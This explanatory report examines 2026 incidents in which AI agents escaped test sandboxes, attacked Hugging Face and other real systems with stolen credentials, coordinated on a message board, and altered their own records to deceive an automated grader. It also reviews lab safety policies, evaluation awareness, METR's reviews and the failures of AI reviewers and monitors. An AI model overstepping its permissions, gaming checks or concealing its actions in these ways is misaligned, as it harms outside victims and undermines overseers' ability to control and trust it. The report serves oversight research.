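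The simplest explanation is a misconfigured environment. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it is surely right. But isolation is also a safeguard, so this explanation supports a broad version of Chan's claim and counts only against the narrow version, in which a lab chose to switch off the decisive safeguard. Misconfiguration doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. It also doesn't explain how AISI's agents got online, because AISI intended them to have internet access.

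Impossible tasks explain more of what happened. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Working time may account for part of this difference, since agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the discussion. The September agent was also stuck, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target.

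AISI's evidence only partly supports this explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent had no legitimate way to finish the task, but agents also exceeded their permitted limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

A third explanation is that training had taught the models to succeed by any means. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, the model probed its surroundings for shortcuts more and more often, and some of these shortcuts earned it rewards, but this is a correlation from one run. Anthropic tested the explanation by further training a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, whereas it had misbehaved less before the extra training. Anthropic used a far higher share of flawed environments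 than normal, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't establish that it caused the incidents. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's faulty reasoning, it found no single root cause.

The last explanation concerns how the models interpreted the evidence they had. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about the internet and appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew much of this and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue.

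Anthropic reached this view partly by editing the evidence at points in the original run and restarting Mythos 5 from there. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same computer output without the history of the run, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system, which is hard to explain if the original run was an honest mistake.

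The other two models differed. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target, and it attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped by itself in the actual incident but carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped by luck.

Biased reasoning about simulations can't be the main explanation for what happened at Hugging Face, because several agents recognised that they were attacking a real outside company. One wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal. Some agents refused to take part.

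The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued much the same in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, which discussed the misbehaviour of OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI disclosed that misbehaviour just before it acknowledged its part in the attack. Mowshowitz welcomed the new safeguards as a second line of defence but thought the basic problem was a model that would get around its instructions to finish a task. Anthropic's later tests give him some support. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A better trained model is safer even with its classifiers off, but 30% is still far too high to do without the other safeguards.

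Chan's cautious version of the causal claim still holds. The Hugging Face attack and the three Anthropic incidents that Anthropic studied in depth support it, because in each case the company's own tests indicate that a safeguard it had left off would probably have stopped the harm or given an early warning. AISI's incident supports it more weakly, as does OpenAI's accident at Irregular, for which nobody has published a comparable test. The September escape clearly involved incomplete or broken safeguards, but it doesn't support the claim that a lab had switched safeguards off.

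His remark about red teaming also holds up. Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

Safeguards were off in most of these incidents, but that was only part of the cause. The models were also prone to harmful behavior, the tasks encouraged it, and the labs either did not monitor closely enough or did not act on what they saw.

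### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework's highest cyber risk level, Critical, applies to a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. When a model reaches that level, the policy commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

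Days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack, several AI safety specialists argued that its models had reached this threshold. In a Fortune article of 25 July, Nolan (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the same conclusion. But he also thought OpenAI could dispute it, because the first definition requires flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind.

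The second definition fits the attack better. No human guided the agents or gave them Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended or whether the strategy was new.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report, and on 28 July OpenAI added that it would assess the incident under its framework after completing its review. In August it decided that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level, and it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. It had also deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind the attack. Those steps resemble what the critics wanted, but they don't resolve Calvin's question about whether the prototype had crossed the threshold.

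A second complaint bears more directly on Chan's warning. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 at the lower level, High, where the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment if the company uses a model heavily in-house. In February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of omitting these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were required only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, and Johnson asked where the safeguards were now.

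OpenAI might reply that a capability test doesn't count as heavy internal use, and the wording may allow that reading. The policy would then require protection for the internal coding work that OpenAI was already mostly monitoring, but not for the tests from which its agents escaped.

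## Whether published safety tests describe models as labs use them

Chan told reporters that the evaluations labs publish before releasing a model "maybe have not been representative" of where it has been used. According to Gioino, Chan based this on the summer's incidents. That is a slightly odd basis, because almost all of those incidents happened during tests. On their own, they show only that one set of tests failed to predict how models would behave in another. Evidence about how models behave in staff's everyday work comes mostly from the companies' risk reports and outside reviews of them.

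### What makes a test representative

A safety test is representative of a use if the model would behave in that use roughly as it did in the test. The test only needs to match the use in the details that change the model's behaviour.

A safety test can misrepresent how a model behaves in a lab's own work even if every result in the test is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent oversteps its permissions in 0.1% of short tasks that have a solution and in 5% of long tasks that have none. If long, unsolvable tasks make up 1% of the test, the agent will overstep in about 0.15% of the test as a whole. If they make up 20% of the real work, it will overstep in about 1.1% of that work, roughly seven times as often. Testing more tasks in the same proportions would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

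A test can also fail to describe an agent in use because the agent behaves differently on the same task under different conditions. For instance, it may have more permissions at work than it had in the test, or it may have detected that it was being tested.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, so they aren't meant to be representative. Chan's complaint applies mainly to alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, and to readers who treat a capability score as a forecast of behaviour.

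### How tests and internal use differ

A company may publish tests of one model while its staff use another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz compares Mythos 5 with Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, so anyone who had seen only the Mythos 5 result would have underestimated the model Anthropic had internally. The gap was just 1.5 points on Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates the difference, because Anthropic had little reason to give an internal tool a full set of general skills.

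Early versions of a model can matter too. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. When Anthropic published a risk report covering Opus 4.6 in February, nobody at the company knew about the break-in. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Timing is also a problem, because outside testers usually see a model shortly before its public release, when staff may already be using it. In September METR (2026) summarised its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which it had been able to access for 10 business days. A test at that stage can inform the decision to release a model but comes too late to inform the decision to let staff use it. OpenAI's new alignment evaluations are better timed because a model must pass them before staff get it. Anthropic's *Risk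 Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment.

METR tested Mythos 5.1 through an API, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model, so the model had whatever tools the tester gave it. An agent working inside a lab may be able to change the lab's code or launch experiments on its computers, and outside tests seldom offer comparable opportunities to do damage. Making tests safer can widen this gap. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The change is sensible after what happened in July, but a test without internet access is a poorer guide to how a model will behave in jobs that need it.

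Real tasks can also be longer than test tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks, but METR didn't have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

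Tests of that length do exist. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and reported that agents could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. But recreating a program is a well-defined task, unlike much research. OpenAI's trouble with its long-running model, whose individual steps could each look acceptable, suggests that long tasks bring out behaviour that short ones don't.

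Which use a test describes also depends on whether the safeguards are on. Cyber evaluations run without the usual safeguards are a poor guide to public use of Fable 5 and a better guide to trusted partners' use of Mythos 5. How well they describe use by Anthropic's own staff depends on which safeguards cover that work, and there have been lapses. Mowshowitz's list of the August report's disclosures includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One instance doesn't show how common such lapses are, but it is closer to what Fortune's headline described than a break-in during a test is.

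A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, and this difference between testing and ordinary use is the hardest to remove. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them far more if the model really is dangerous, which is the case the tests are supposed to detect.

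An example with invented numbers illustrates his point. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, a pass cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts that chance only to about 4.7%. The company would learn almost nothing from a pass in the second case, though it would see the same result in both.

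Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in Anthropic's incidents by treating real systems as simulated. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it classifies a task as a test is dangerous in any real job that resembles one, so its recklessness in a test matters even if it correctly identified the test.

### What companies publish about internal use

The most representative evidence about internal use comes from monitoring it, because no test designer has to guess what staff will ask the model to do. Anthropic, for example, reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. But that figure includes only detected cases, and a small percentage can still be a lot of cases, since 0.01% of a million outputs is 100.

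Anthropic's August report is the most detailed of these documents. Its 186 pages cover unreleased models and include a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, with evaluations of that monitoring. According to a blogger's guide to it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart. Mowshowitz, who had at first been sceptical of such reports, was grateful for this one and thought Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to.

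A system card can look more independent than it is. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 assessment that appeared in Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It supplemented this with a small amount of its own testing. METR discloses all of this at the top of the summary, but a reader who sees an outside organisation's name may still assume that it did most of the measuring.

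Reports on internal use also arrive late. Anthropic's August report came out on 14 August and describes the company as of 15 July, when Model 2 was already its most capable model. Anthropic therefore had Model 2 for at least 30 days, and possibly much longer, before the public learned of it. METR's study of agents inside four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report*, covered the month to 16 March and appeared about nine weeks later, on 19 May. A delay of a month or two is short for a careful report but long given how quickly labs were replacing their models in 2026.

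A better measure of the delay would start on the day a model reaches the staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR studied how fast Anthropic was progressing, it used the date each model became available to most of the company's employees. For a model that is never released, this date is the nearest equivalent of a launch date. Labs could publish it routinely without revealing anything about how they built the model.

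Much of this reporting depends on the companies' goodwill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main safety policy, contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Guidelight, which compared five companies' public documents in August, considered the lack of information a failing in itself. According to Nolan, it objected that the companies were asking for trust in increasingly autonomous systems while keeping much of their safety arrangements opaque.

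### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published an outside assessment of the part of Anthropic's report most relevant to Chan's claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined whether Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July.

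For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as the product of how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do and what share of that harm would get past the safeguards. It considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It looks at eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company, sabotaging safety research or planting back doors in code for future models to use. Anthropic thought its arguments pointed to a very low risk but settled on "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the quantities.

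The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's (2026) March review of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 had also drawn on outside research and METR's own measurements of the model. Anthropic engaged the October reviewers before it announced deeper access for outside evaluators, so they did not have that access. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments and did not alter their conclusions.

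Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' limited capabilities meant a misaligned model could do little harm. They were much less persuaded that alignment training made misalignment unlikely or that safeguards would contain it.

This kind of reassurance rests on models' limited capabilities, so it needs frequent updating as models improve. The review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report describes, and by then Anthropic had newer models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The tests needed for an update are also becoming too easy, and in June METR could not put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

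Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a more serious criticism than Chan's, because an unrepresentative test may still provide some information, while a method that would return "low" whether the risk was low or high provides none about the risk.

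The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz had suspected something similar from public information alone. Anthropic's argument relies on the idea that staff would notice from their automated monitoring if models were behaving very badly. Mowshowitz pointed out that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that nobody noticed until OpenAI's troubles prompted Anthropic to look.

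METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's previous risk report. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. In both reviews METR agreed that the risk was low despite the weaknesses of Anthropic's tests, though readers could easily mistake that headline conclusion for an endorsement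 of the tests.

### Ajeya Cotra's argument for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that auditing the labs' safety claims is premature. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong and an agreed way to check it, and Cotra thinks the field has neither for the risk of humans losing control of AI. The companies' claims are too general to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

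She therefore wants outside investigators to produce evidence before anyone tries to certify anything. They would form hypotheses about what might be going wrong, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but no longer their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects rival labs to benefit, because they find it socially and legally hard to share details in private and learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than lab employees from moving fast, could join the argument over safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company could shop around for a friendly evaluator.

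The October review illustrates her point, although she wrote before it came out. METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring is public, but the examples behind it are not, so readers cannot check the opinion or judge how bad the examples were.

The main objection is that this evidence is valuable to competitors. This objection came up in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study with much better access. The evaluators shared their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by arguing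 that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research.

The case for redaction is partly about safety. Someone who worries, as Cotra does, that AI is advancing too fast should not want every lab to learn the fastest lab's methods. A precise account of what a monitor looks for would also help people evade it. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack left out the prompts and code its investigators had used.

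These objections are strong for training methods and the exact triggers of a monitor, but weak for error rates, the dates on which staff received a model, and how sure a company is of its own conclusions. Anthropic's August report has an example of the last. In the public version, Brinsa reports, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

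The difference mattered because the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR thought this plausible in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Admitting doubt about the factor of 2 would not have helped competitors learn how to build a faster lab.

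## How outsiders checked OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

METR could compare Anthropic's public and private wording only because it saw both. Anyone can make a similar comparison for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI and METR each published an account of it on 26 August. The attack is also a good test of Chan's remarks that nobody can completely trust the labs to report on the safety of their models, and that the AI tools investigators use to review agents' records are "super, super unreliable".

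### METR's terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first message board in May and their attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the attack or its plans to prevent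 another.

In July METR had called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's terms omitted three topics from that proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The exclusion of safeguards matters more for assessing Chan's warning. METR said in a footnote that the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had not tested this.

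METR wrote its own report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to METR's conclusions.

One of the noted removals concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the model behind most of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, a small number of staff used this model for internal research, so OpenAI had deployed it internally as well as testing it. Readers can't check what that use involved from METR's public report.

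METR also admitted that it worried its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This pressure influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Three visits and three sets of records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and received about 200 more before the first visit ended. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

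METR had already told OpenAI on 3 August that it could either supply broader data or let METR proceed with what it had and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the data would take too long. After the 30% estimate, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that produced them, and it estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

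The third visit changed the sample size, and it was also when METR first discovered that some agents had altered parts of their own records. A report based on the first two visits would have omitted this, even though everyone involved was acting in good faith.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

OpenAI and METR both attribute most of the attack to the internal research model and a small part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR put at about 5% of the agents. Both partly blame impossible tasks and long running times, and both found much more evidence of agents trying to fool automated checks than of agents trying to fool people. OpenAI dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to 09:41 on 10 July and METR to about 09:40, but OpenAI counted 14 credentials and METR counted two.

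This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report. Both also depended heavily on OpenAI's records.

OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, before the attack began. The agents believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR's account is more worrying because in it the agents were trying to conceal their cheating, not just to cheat.

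The two reports' accounts of altered records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI said none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts. All were small and obvious tests, and METR believed a real grader would have used records like these. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. METR had sent OpenAI a draft with its new findings on 19 August, a week before both reports came out, so OpenAI had time to address it.

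METR also found that the agents tampered with the record of their actions. A search for agents manipulating their written reasoning found no evidence of it. This corrects the September briefing, in which Manning said the agents had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts.

METR counted about 700 attacking agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted that count with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. METR also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person and found none, though a handful had considered it.

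Much of the information found only in OpenAI's report reflects badly on OpenAI, including the warnings it failed to act on and the attack on its own network, which involved a second unreleased model from the same family as Astra. But the report is also the only source for OpenAI's claims about what its newer monitoring would have caught. METR could not examine any of this. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

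Some questions about the attack may never be answered. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which slowed the attack. METR could not find out why, though it suspected that an outside process had ended them. METR could not run the main model to see whether it would behave the same way again, and OpenAI said its researchers couldn't either. Some of the agents' activity is missing from the transcripts, partly because their computing environments had reset. METR also could not rule out that an agent had altered a record too skilfully for anyone to notice.

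### How far readers can trust OpenAI

METR found no sign that OpenAI had withheld parts of the transcripts it supplied, and described the staff as forthcoming. The comparison therefore supports Chan's mild claim that nobody should trust the labs *completely*, but not the suspicion that OpenAI made up its account. The outsiders corrected or complicated that account on the questions they were allowed to investigate, and nobody knows whether they would have done the same on the questions OpenAI excluded.

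Critics concentrated on those exclusions. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access to information. METR had already answered much of this question in its report.

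Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did. The attack is therefore a partial exception to the claim by Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in an opinion piece for Fortune, that the public knew of the summer's hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the culprit without OpenAI's help. A victim with good records can check a lab's account without the lab's permission, but only for the part of an incident that reached the victim's computers.

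### Why people could not read the records unaided

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The message board was smaller, with more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person could read it in about 15 weeks. But the messages were dense strings of abbreviations, and many made little sense without the transcripts of the agents that had written them.

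The investigators had six days. They had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected extracts themselves. Sol's cyber classifiers interfered with the work at first, until OpenAI provided access without that safeguard. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which METR had to accept without verifying. The analysis was often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings.

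### What the AI reviewers got wrong

One reviewer omitted a large amount of data from a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the altered records. A later search, designed to find them, identified 96 transcripts with alterations but still missed several others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the main message board.

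The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second reviewer to check the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

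METR reported little evidence of agents trying to hide from people, but this reassuring finding is less certain because the reviewers it relied on may have read the agents' reasoning too charitably. METR also considered whether the reviewers might be lying. It was using Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to investigate other copies of Sol. METR found no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

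METR thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Greenblatt was blunter, describing the AI analysis as "often missing key details, wrong" in a post quoted by Kahn. Chan's phrase, "super, super unreliable", is slightly stronger, but METR and Greenblatt essentially agree with him.

His description is less fair to tasks whose answers people could check. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so METR used AI to help build a method for estimating the times. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds. The test favoured stretches with many known times, and a few estimates elsewhere were off by hours, but the investigators could measure these errors. They had no such test for a reviewer's opinion about what an agent had meant. METR also considered the investigation completely infeasible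 without AI in the time available, so the realistic alternative to unreliable reviewers was to leave most of the records unread.

### A worked example with 70,000 messages

A reviewer can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 70,000 messages, or 700, are troubling. If an AI reviewer catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 69,300 harmless messages, it will flag 630 troubling messages and 3,465 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its flags will be right, and it will miss 70 troubling messages.

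These figures are invented, and far more than 1% of the real board was troubling, since agents used much of it to discuss cheating. The example is closer to a search for something rare, such as when METR's reviewers looked for agents that had considered warning a person. They returned 10 cases, and between three and six were real.

A person could read all 4,095 flagged messages and throw out the false alarms. Finding the 70 missed messages is harder because they are scattered among 65,905 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them.

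A second AI reviewer can reduce false alarms or missed messages, depending on how the investigators combine the results. The table covers the case where the second reviewer is as accurate as the first.

| Method | Troubling messages flagged | Troubling messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 630 | 70 | 3,465 | 15% |
| Two independent reviewers, flag if either objects | 693 | 7 | 6,757 | 9% |
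| Two independent reviewers, flag only if both object | 567 | 133 | 173 | 77% |
| Two reviewers that make identical mistakes | 630 | 70 | 3,465 | 15% |

The middle two rows hold only if the reviewers make mistakes independently. If a message fooled the first reviewer because of how its model was trained, another copy of that model will probably be fooled too. In the extreme case, in the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing but cost. It may even do harm if investigators mistake its agreement for confirmation. The two Sol reviewers that played down the malicious code submission shared this kind of blind spot.

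A reviewer built by another company would probably share fewer blind spots with Sol, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's model read its agents' private reasoning. Investigators could also plant messages they know to be troubling and count how many the reviewers miss, but this would measure the error rate only for the kinds of trouble the investigators had thought of.

Kahn took the reviewers' poor performance as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to use AI models to monitor other models' reasoning. The doubt is reasonable, but a monitor has an easier job than an investigator because it only has to raise the alarm early, not explain the attack, and 700 agents give it many chances to do so. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of catching each agent would miss all 700 in fewer than one in a thousand attacks. But the chances are independent only if the monitor misses the agents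 for different reasons. Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and the same claim from 700 agents might have misled it every time.

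## The October 2026 plan for outside investigators and who controls their access

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms that OpenAI set, and nobody could overrule OpenAI when it left a question out. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised outsiders better terms. On 5 October, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide presented this kind of promise as a joint project in an article titled *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Tom's Guide wrote that outside experts could help investigate dangerous AI behaviour, but added under the headline that "big tech still controls the access".

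The closest match to an October 2026 plan for outside investigators is a pair of public commitments from 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the companies' chief executives, each said his company would let independent evaluators work inside it. "Plan" may be too strong a word for two separate promises. Six days later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quoted a White House official who complained that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything".

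### What Amodei and Altman promised

Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei promised to give a team of evaluators desks and badges at Anthropic's offices and let them see its training and safety procedures. The evaluators could publish their main findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could reveal what access they had been refused. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the promised access as permanent and equal to an employee's, and reports that Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. Amodei made his promise in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

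Under this arrangement, investigators are already on site, so they can begin an inquiry without waiting for something to go wrong. That would have made a difference in the summer, when METR's team reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also has a procedure for individual incidents, which it announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI tracks and investigates misaligned behaviour and then discloses it, and according to Curi it involves outside auditors in the more complex cases. Because the inquiry starts inside the company, auditors can't help with an incident that OpenAI hasn't noticed.

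Ough was cautious about both promises because OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" team in 2023 to keep very capable AI under control, then dissolved it within a year. But he thought Amodei's proposal might last longer because it could help the labs avoid legislation.

### What an evaluator can learn from inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this could work. Five of its eight authors are from GovAI, as are Chan and Manning.

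Most outside testers have only sent requests to a model through an API. They can learn a lot about the model this way, but not whether the agents that staff use every day run with monitoring on, what those agents have permission to do, or whether anybody reads the alerts. Chan's claim about missing internal safeguards is mostly about these matters, and an embedded evaluator could check it directly.

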